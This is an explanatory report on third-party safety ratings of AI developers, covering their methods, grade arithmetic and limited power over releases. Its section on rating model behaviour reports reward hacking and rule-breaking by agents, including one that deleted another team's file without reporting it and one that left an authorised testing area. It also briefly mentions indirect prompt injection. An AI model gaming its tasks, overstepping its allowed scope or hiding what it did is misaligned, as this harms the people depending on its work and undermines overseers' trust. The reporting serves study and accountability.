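# Can third-party safety ratings of AI developers constrain deployment, and what powers would they need?

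## What is a safety rating, and what would it mean for one to constrain a release?

A safety rating is a published grade or score that compares companies that develop and release AI models on their safety practices. Academic researchers and non-profit organisations have issued such ratings since 2023, mostly for companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. The raters are independent of the developers and have no legal power to demand documents, order inspections or stop a company from releasing a model. People working in AI governance disagree about whether ratings can influence releases anyway, and about what powers raters would need if ratings cannot.

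In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The grades had no legal effect, so even the companies that failed remained free to release models. The index's summary gives its purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute also could not make companies take part. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek never answered its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

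### Ratings, evaluations, audits, certificates and licences

People often use these words interchangeably for any outside scrutiny of an AI company, but they differ in what evidence the assessor uses, who has the authority to compel that evidence, and what follows from a bad result.

| | Evidence | Who may compel it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Public material, plus whatever developers volunteer | Nobody | A low published grade |
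| Evaluation | The behaviour of a model under test | Nobody, unless a contract or law gives the tester a right | Whatever the developer decides |
| Audit | Records, systems and interviews, checked against a stated standard | Whoever the contract or law names | A finding that the developer falls short; any penalty comes from elsewhere |
| Certification | Proof that a product or organisation meets stated requirements | Nobody, but the certifier can refuse the certificate | No certificate, or the loss of one |
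| Licence | Whatever the law requires an applicant to submit | A public authority | The developer may not lawfully proceed |

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari found in November 2026 that much of this testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models. Outside testers can usually query a model and read its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this black-box access in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

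METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, once published a clarification that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was not an audit, because evaluations are easily mistaken for audits. The testers had signed non-disclosure agreements. They had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and nobody formally expected their findings to inform the decision to deploy. In OpenAI's case, they did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the versions they did have (train them further for particular tasks). OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for the model that reliably judging its riskier capabilities would require both the final version and the ability to fine-tune it.

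An audit needs a standard set in advance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far "specified requirements" are fulfilled. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing frontier AI also requires deep and secure access to non-public information. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, by that definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted METR's later review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Frontier AI auditing also lacked an agreed standard as late as September 2026, when Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody had settled what a rigorous AI audit involves.

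Certification goes one step beyond an audit, in that an independent body states that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives examples such as the certificates that companies hold for information security or food safety management. The certifier can suspend or withdraw its statement when the holder no longer meets the requirements. But ISO/IEC is explicit that such a statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. Losing one takes a product off the market only where a law or a customer insists on the certificate.

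Under a licensing system, by contrast, a product is barred until government approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation" as a system in which government legally clears a product for development, production and marketing, and takes as its models the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. (Aviation law calls its approval of an aircraft design a "type certification", but it counts as a licence here because government grants it.) The authority hardly needs to chase evidence, because an applicant who withholds it gets no approval. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a version for AI. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), their proposal would require developers to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and would let regulators audit applicants.

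### From evidence to consequence

Suppose a rating body concludes that a developer's safeguards are too weak for the model it is about to release. Five things have to happen for that conclusion to constrain the release. Of these, today's rating bodies fully control only judging and publishing.

1. The rating body sees the evidence. It can read everything that is public, and it can ask for more, but the developer decides whether to answer. The details that matter most may well be confidential, and some for good reason: Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats so that nobody can misuse it.
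2. It judges the evidence against a standard. Here the rating body is in charge. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded the companies against absolute standards of performance, and each expert decided how much weight to give to what.
3. It publishes the judgement or reports it to somebody who can act. A rating body needs no permission for this, since it works mainly from public material.
4. Somebody attaches a consequence. Customers, investors, insurers, courts and governments can do this. A rating body can only hope that they will.
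5. All of this happens before deployment. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published in July, and in early December its homepage still listed that edition as the latest. It also grades companies, not individual models awaiting release. A model that comes out between two editions is therefore in use before the panel has considered it.

Evaluators who work under contract can have the reverse problem. METR tested versions of GPT-4 before its public release, so it had better and earlier evidence than any rating body, but it could not publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside developers with a right to publish their findings.

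One organisation does not need to control all five links. For example, a government could refuse to buy models from developers below a certain grade, which would give the ratings consequences without giving the rating body new powers. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that governments write audits into procurement rules. But the chain fails if any link is missing. A legal penalty attached to a grade based on press releases would mostly reward developers that write good press releases.

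### How strong is a constraint?

"Constrain" can mean at least three things, and claims about the influence of ratings are hard to assess without knowing which one is meant.

The weakest kind of constraint, which includes reputational pressure, makes a release less attractive to the developer. A developer with a poor grade may lose some customers or recruits, or miss out on a better insurance premium, but it can still release the model unchanged and on schedule if it accepts those losses.

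Outside scrutiny can also change the conditions of a release, so that the model comes out with a flaw repaired, a safeguard added or fewer people allowed to use it. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, found safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. However, the developers had agreed to the tests, and repairing a flaw in time for launch does not show that a company would cancel a launch over one it could not fix in time.

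The strongest constraint is prevention, where the developer may not release the model at all, whatever it is willing to pay. A refused licence would have this effect, and a government order can too. NDTV reported one such order in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, to foreigners. The government lifted the block on 30 June. The order prevented release only to foreign users, so for the model as a whole it was a condition on who could have it. Anthropic had already restricted access more narrowly in April by giving Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations.

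### What counts as deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether the users are the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. Use inside the developer's company is called internal deployment. It matters here because almost everything a rating body can observe happens outside the company.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) noted that developers often use models internally and test them with hired workers before any wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Somebody can also steal or leak a model during that period. The paper concluded that licensing deployment alone might not be enough, and that licensing development could be a useful complement. Brundage and colleagues take the same view of audits. They expect that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only, in which case testing the public products would not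 reveal the risk. "Before deployment" is therefore ambiguous, since a rating issued the day before a public launch may come months after risks arise inside the company. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, "rather than after".

Models with open weights raise a different problem of timing. The weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers reach the model over the internet, so it can watch how they use it, add safeguards, or withdraw it. The UK government noted in its 2023 guidance on frontier AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quote, that release through such an interface preserves "the ability to update or roll back a model after deployment".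 Once a developer has published the weights, it can do little more than take down its own download page, because other people hold copies that it cannot retrieve or alter. Keeping the weights out of circulation therefore requires a constraint before release, since a later one can at best limit who goes on offering or using the model. This matters in practice because, as Whitehead (2026) reported in December in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open models fared worst in a new comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

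### A short history of the ratings

The practice took shape around the UK government's AI Safety Summit in late 2023. On 27 October, shortly before the summit, the government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, then scored each company's policy against the recommendations, giving two points for each practice it met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points, a B on the group's scale, and Meta came last with 48%, an F.

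This was explicitly a rapid review, and it scored what companies had written rather than what they did. It found that none of the six companies met one practice that bears directly on releases: preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including by rapidly rolling back or withdrawing a model.

The same year, researchers led by Stanford University published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored developers on how much they disclosed about their models. Disclosure is narrower than safety, since a company can thoroughly describe poor safeguards. In 2024 SaferAI, a French non-profit, began to rate how developers manage risk, and the Future of Life Institute published its first index that November, covering six companies. The institute's December 2025 edition covered eight, and Davies (2025) reported in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* that none of them had a credible plan to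 prevent catastrophic risks. Different people awarded Anthropic's B in 2023 and its C+ in 2026, using different standards, so the grades do not show that the company got worse.

### The positions in dispute

Some people think publicity is enough, because developers who care about their customers, staff and reputation will compete for good grades. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called this a "race to the top", though they wanted regulation as well. Others think ratings work only when the law attaches consequences to them. They can cite Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which described a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. A third group thinks only a public authority, and not a private rating body, should have the power to demand evidence and stop a release, as public authorities do for aircraft and medicines.

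## How are the current ratings made, and what do they measure?

The Future of Life Institute describes the method of its Summer 2026 index in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct most of a grade. SaferAI's method is narrower. It scores only what developers write in their safety frameworks, which are their policies on which risks to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Both methods mostly rate companies by their documents. Since December 2026, a public tracker has also ranked individual models by how they behave, and its ranking differs from theirs in ways that matter for release decisions.

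### From evidence to grade in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth so far. It considered which companies ranked highly on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, which were still investing in frontier models, and whether the group covered North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

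The institute then collected evidence on 37 indicators, which it groups into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk |
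| Existential safety | 4 | Plans, research and internal controls for AI that could match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, signed commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation |

Only four of the 37 indicators are scores from benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers run on the models. All four are in the current harms domain. The other indicators cover what a company has published, promised, built into its products or done.

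Most of the evidence is public: the technical documents that companies release with their models, research papers, policies, interviews with executives and news reports. To fill gaps, the institute emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover topics such as outside testing and internal deployment. This year the institute also asked companies to disclose any financial or governance ties to their outside evaluators. Five of the nine companies returned the survey.

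On 3 June the institute sent the evidence to seven volunteer reviewers. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, and one runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also gave them background on Chinese law, the EU's code of practice and several US state laws, so they could judge, for example, whether a Chinese company published little because its regulator expected little. The reviewers did not have to treat compliance with those laws as the standard for a passing grade.

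Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, so not all seven graded every domain. They gave each company one letter per domain and chose their own weights, so one reviewer could treat the lack of outside testing as decisive while another gave it little weight. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

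| Company | Published score | Grade | Average of its six domain letters (calculated) | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.57 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.68 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | No |
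| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 | No |

### Retracing the arithmetic

The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's letters, in the order of the domains above, are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which gives:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

All nine companies have a published score higher than the average of their letter grades. The institute probably calculates the scores from the reviewers' unrounded averages and then rounds each average down to a letter, though this is an inference. The overall grades are clearly rounded down. Anthropic's published score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but Anthropic got a C+. xAI's 0.65 became an F, although a D- begins at 0.7.

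So the letters can make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition to a C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. A difference that small could come from the panel alone. If four reviewers graded each domain, and two of them had raised OpenAI by one step in a single domain, say from C to C+, its overall score would have gone up by 0.025, about what it needed to keep the C+. The panel also gained a new member between the two editions. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba is one hundredth of a point and is best read as a tie.

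The choice of domains has a larger effect. Existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+, and six companies got an F. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, and says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. Someone who thinks those risks are remote might want to leave it out. Without it, Anthropic's five remaining letter grades average 2.80. Working back from its published overall score of 2.66 gives between 2.85 and 2.94, depending on the unrounded score behind the D+. Either way, Anthropic's overall grade rises from a C+ to a B-.

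The domain has a lot of influence on whether the industry looks mediocre or bad, but it hardly changes the order of the companies. The same calculation for the other eight leaves every company in place, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI asks the narrower question of how well a developer would be managing its risks if it did everything its safety framework promises. The most detailed public account of its approach is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores the frameworks of 12 developers. The paper takes its standard from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, on the grounds that the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies.

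By that standard, a good framework sets its rules in advance. The developer first states its risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the developer picks a proxy, such as how many hacking tasks the model can complete. It also picks a measure of how well its safeguards work, such as the share of malicious requests they block. If the model crosses a set threshold on the first measure, the safeguards must meet a threshold on the second. If they cannot, the developer stops development or deployment until they do. The framework should also explain why safeguards that meet the threshold keep the risk within the developer's tolerance.

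The authors broke this ideal down into 65 weighted criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance (who decides, and who checks the decision). They scored 12 frameworks on every criterion, making 780 judgements. For each judgement, they published a score, the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company can therefore point to the exact judgement it disputes. This isn't possible with the Future of Life Institute's grades, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

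Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The authors also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best developer on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median. It is evidence against the complaint that the standard is impossible for such a young industry, at least up to 54%, because some developer had already committed to each of the practices counted. The gap was widest in governance, where the peer ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. It was narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 39% against 17%. The authors suggest this may be because the methods for analysing frontier AI risks are still being developed.

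Some of the low scores concern a framework's central purpose. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described something like that role in detail. Important decisions were qualified with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

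The study acknowledges that a documented commitment may not match what the company does, that its criteria check whether a commitment is present rather than whether it is good, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could therefore raise its score by rewriting its framework and changing nothing else, while a careful company with a thin framework would score badly.

The study and the index also show how much a grade depends on its scale. For the index's safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had gathered, but had its own panel do the scoring. That panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. Anthropic had revised its framework in between, so the two groups judged different versions. Still, a customer would probably think the framework fairly good after seeing only the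 B-, and poor after seeing only the 34%.

### Rating what models do

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, the comparison Whitehead reported on the next day. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks. The one that got the most attention tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. In an example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a model had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

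Gray Swan tested each model for reward hacking in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, running each scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models from 16.6% to 44.1%. The two highest rates came from closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

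The gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be chance, but the differences among the leaders could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 (the range within which its true rate plausibly lies) runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each model had 125 runs (25 scenarios repeated five times), Astra's 0.8% corresponds to a single run.

A rate also depends heavily on which temptations the tester includes. Gray Swan has run a reward-hacking benchmark, probably the same one or a close relative, on a model called Beam, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks the results down by situation. In one exercise, Beam had to break into a system while staying within an authorised area. It stayed inside the area in all five attempts when it could finish the exercise there, but left in four out of five when it could finish only by leaving. In another test, it adopted an insecure fix from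 an internal forum in 6 of 44 attempts. A tester could easily make Beam look honest or dishonest by changing the mix of scenarios.

Other tests for cheating bear this out, because they disagree about who cheats most:

- The UK AI Security Institute counted how often models broke the rules in cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each model. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, two Claude models had rates of 7.8% and 9.1%, and three GPT models had rates between 11.4% and 14.1%.
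- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which used a mix of coding and other tasks, also found the lowest rates in Claude models. The highest were in xAI's Grok 4.
- In *BAITBENCH* (2026), where researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of seven agents, at 76.1%. The lowest, at 20.8%, belonged to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.
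- *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) planted weaknesses in tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated far more than the other four models, and more explicit instructions did not bring it under control.

These studies used different generations of models, so some of the disagreement may be real change between versions. But *BAITBENCH* is a reason not to treat a low rate on one test as a trait of a company's models in general, and the same caution applies to the tracker's other benchmarks. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page.

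Because Gray Swan tests behaviour, it does not have to rely on what a developer says about its model, as the document-based ratings do. It publishes its results for each model and environment for free, so others can examine them. Its independence is less clear, because although it pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, it also sells private evaluations to developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises that service to the same kind of companies the tracker ranks. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. These ties give readers a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests, though they do not show that any result is biased.

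Behavioural tests also leave out most of what the index covers. They cannot show whether a developer protects its model weights from theft, whether its staff can safely report a problem, or who at the company has the authority to stop a release.

### Disclosure or safety?

The document-based ratings face a harder problem because they rely on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A reviewer who finds nothing about a safeguard often cannot tell whether the company lacks it or has not disclosed it. Companies publish very little about some practices. For example, the institute could not assess how much companies invest in securing their model weights because they rarely publish this information.

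The five companies that answered the survey hold the first five places, and the four that did not answer hold the last four. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more evidence to credit. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire, in which case silence is reasonable evidence of poor practice. But some companies may be losing marks only because they do not cooperate with this particular institute, and readers cannot tell these explanations apart using the published grades.

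The index measures safety practices as well as openness. Companies get credit for running controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and for having outsiders test it before release, and a company cannot truthfully report these things without doing them. Openness also has value in itself, because outsiders cannot correct a safety policy they cannot read. The index is weakest against a company that publishes polished but misleading documents. Such a company would score well until an employee, a journalist or an accident revealed what it actually does. The institute does use investigative reporting and documented incidents as evidence, which helps, but that evidence usually arrives after the fact.

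The current harms domain relies on benchmarks and reported incidents. The institute warns that these probably understate the harm, because effects such as self-harm linked to chatbots or the loss of independent thinking are hard to count or attribute. It advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautioned business readers that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

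The ratings also depend on the reviewers' outlook. The institute chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Several have publicly argued that advanced AI poses extreme risks or needs regulation. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. A panel that expected slower progress, or thought existing controls were sufficient, might have been more lenient about existential safety. The reviewers' views may well be correct, though, and it would be hard to find experts with no opinion on the subject.

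Some indicators also reflect a position on policy. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company that openly explains why it opposes such a ban may lose credit, even though it has shared information.

Mistral, which came last, has objected that the framework does not suit open models. Some indicators do fit them badly. One measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder once the weights are public. Another measures whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its deployed models, although whoever runs an open model can write their own.

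But these indicators cannot explain most of Mistral's result. It received an F in five domains, including governance and safety frameworks, and a company that publishes its models' weights can still protect whistleblowers and write down how it handles risk. The institute applies the same standards to every company. It recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its weak benchmark results. It could have given the same advice to a developer of closed models. Z.ai, which also publishes the weights of its models, came fifth.

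### How far the raters agree

Anthropic came first in the 2023 review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, SaferAI's 2025 study and the Summer 2026 index. These results support each other less than they seem to, because all three raters relied heavily on what companies had published, and the index borrowed part of its method and evidence from SaferAI. A company that publishes thorough documents would tend to do well in all three ratings, whether or not it follows those documents.

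Tests of behaviour are better confirmation because they use a different kind of evidence, and they partly agree with the index at the extremes. The index's top two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also lead Gray Swan's reward-hacking ranking, though in the opposite order, and xAI does poorly in both. For these three companies, better documents seem to go with better behaviour, at least on this test.

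The ratings agree less about companies in the middle, whose order varies even between domains of the index. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba overall and has a higher grade than both in four of the six domains. In current harms, the domain that contains the benchmarks, Meta got a D- and the two Chinese companies each got a C-. The Future of Life Institute noted that Alibaba's benchmark performance was stronger than expected, but attributed much of both Chinese companies' ratings to the rules they operate under rather than to their own leadership.

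Google is the strongest counterexample to using a company's grade to judge a release. Google DeepMind came third in the index with a C, and that single grade covers models with very different cheating rates. In Faisal's account of the tracker, its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, more than any other model in the ranking.

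## Have ratings changed what AI companies do?

Even an imprecise grade could influence a company if its customers, staff or regulators notice it. Since 2023, several developers have disclosed more about their models, answered long questionnaires or published internal policies after a rating body asked them to. But there is no public record of a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of a safety rating.

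Governments did interfere with releases in 2026, but for reasons unrelated to ratings. The Future of Life Institute reports in its Summer 2026 edition that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public launch in June. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic and OpenAI were the two highest-rated developers, so good grades did not protect them from a government worried about their models' capabilities.

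Ratings may also have effects that outsiders cannot see. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios in July 2026 that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half the companies had answered the survey, after showing little or no interest at first. Tegmark has an obvious reason to want the index to matter, and Axios reports no example of a decision that changed.

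### Who could act on a grade?

A business that buys AI services could refuse to deal with any developer graded below a C, but there is no public example of one doing so. The closest thing to evidence is in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a Stanford-led index that scores how much developers disclose. Of the 13 companies scored, the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Business buyers may demand more information from suppliers than consumers do, but that would not mean that any of them consulted the index, and these companies may be more open for other reasons.

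In the best-documented public procurement case, the top-rated company lost a contract. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, which it graded C+, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. According to NDTV, the Pentagon later banned the company over disagreements on AI safety. xAI, which the institute gave a failing grade, had committed to supplying military AI "without ideological constraints". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about terms of use, not its rating, but it shows that a large government buyer may see a developer's safety restrictions as a reason to go elsewhere.

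Investors could demand a discount from a badly rated developer, and a company that lists its shares has to tell buyers about serious risks to its business, which might include a poor safety record. No fund, bank or stock exchange is known to have acted on an AI safety grade. In late 2025, Wan and colleagues described OpenAI as the most valuable private company in the world and Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. Both had just lost points on the transparency index. Any penalty from investors was too small to notice from outside, though this does not prove that they ignore ratings, because many things affect a company's value.

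An insurer could charge a badly rated developer more, and a researcher could turn down its job offer, but there is no public evidence that ratings have led to either. Effects on recruitment would be especially hard to observe, since candidates rarely say publicly why they declined a job.

Journalists pay attention to the ratings. The Future of Life Institute lists *The Guardian*, *The Economist*, *TIME*, Semafor and Bloomberg among the outlets that covered its Summer 2025 edition. Coverage can also draw a response that the institute cannot get by itself. Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without success, but after Mistral came last, it gave statements to AFP and Axios. Mistral defended its approach and did not promise to change anything. It argued that customers can build their own safety controls into an open model, and that independent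 scrutiny of such models is a check on the power of a few companies.

Legislators have made the most concrete use of a rating. According to Wan and colleagues, the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, both incorporated the 2023 transparency index. If the index team's account of its own influence is right, the index mattered more because it gave lawmakers a ready-made list of things to ask about than because it embarrassed particular companies. Companies can't ignore those questions as easily when they appear in a statute as when a rater asks them.

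### The AI Safety Index over four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), on 11 December 2024. United Nations University reported that it gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. The institute's second edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), followed in July 2025 and found "modest progress by some companies in certain domains". By the third edition, in December 2025, all five companies had better grades than in the first. OpenAI had risen to a C+, Google DeepMind to a C, and xAI and Meta to a D.

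Then the improvement stopped. Of the eight companies in both the third and fourth editions, only Meta had a higher score in July 2026.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Change by July 2026 | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | -0.01 | B to C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | -0.03 | B to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | -0.07 | C+ both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | -0.11 | D to F |
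| Z.ai | 1.12 | -0.24 | D+ to F |
| xAI | 1.17 | -0.52 | D to D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | -0.55 | D to F |

The average score of these eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three companies' scores changed too little to mean much, but xAI's and DeepSeek's each changed by about half a grade.

The Future of Life Institute changed its method slightly between the editions, adding two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, while the panel lost two members and gained one. The new indicators probably do not explain the fall in grades, because both belong to the current harms domain, where four of the eight companies improved. The fall is clearest in risk assessment, which had six indicators both times and where six companies got a worse grade. One practice that declined in that domain was the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps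 people do harm. The institute noted in December 2025 that Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of tests. By June 2026, no company had run one for the flagship model under review.

A company's grade can fall even if it has not cut back on safety work. Reviewers judge for themselves what counts as adequate, and they may expect more as models become more dangerous. A company that kept its tests the same while its models improved could reasonably lose marks.

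### What companies did after being marked down

The survey gives the clearest evidence of an effect, because no law requires companies to answer it. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that four of the five American companies now responded and only Meta did not. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were praised that month for completing the survey. The institute's advice to Meta in that edition included completing it, and Meta did so in the next round.

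However, xAI failed to submit a response in 2026 for the first time since the index began. Its reasons are not public, but it had kept responding after earlier low grades, as its overall grade rose from a D- to a D over the first three editions. Meta joined the respondents as xAI dropped out, so their number stayed at five while the number of companies in the index rose from eight to nine. Participation has grown since the first edition, as Tegmark said, but not between the last two.

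OpenAI may have published its whistleblowing policy because of press coverage rather than to get a better grade. According to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the second edition partly by publishing the policy and sharing information with the Future of Life Institute. But the institute says OpenAI published the policy only after journalists had revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit what staff may say about the company.

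There is stronger evidence that the rating influenced Anthropic. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with sharing more details of its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish a version soon. Anthropic had published one by the following summer. Nearly half of the survey is about whistleblowing, so Anthropic knew that the institute was paying attention to the subject. But California had passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that also protects whistleblowers, before the December edition came out, and Anthropic may have been preparing to comply with it.

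Only those two of the nine companies have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind has shared details of its policy but not the full text. Tegmark singled out its openness on the subject as progress when he spoke to Kulp. The Future of Life Institute found that the published policies describe how staff can report a concern, but even the best scored at or near zero on how the company should investigate it. Reviewers thought several companies treated staff worse than their policies implied, and criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

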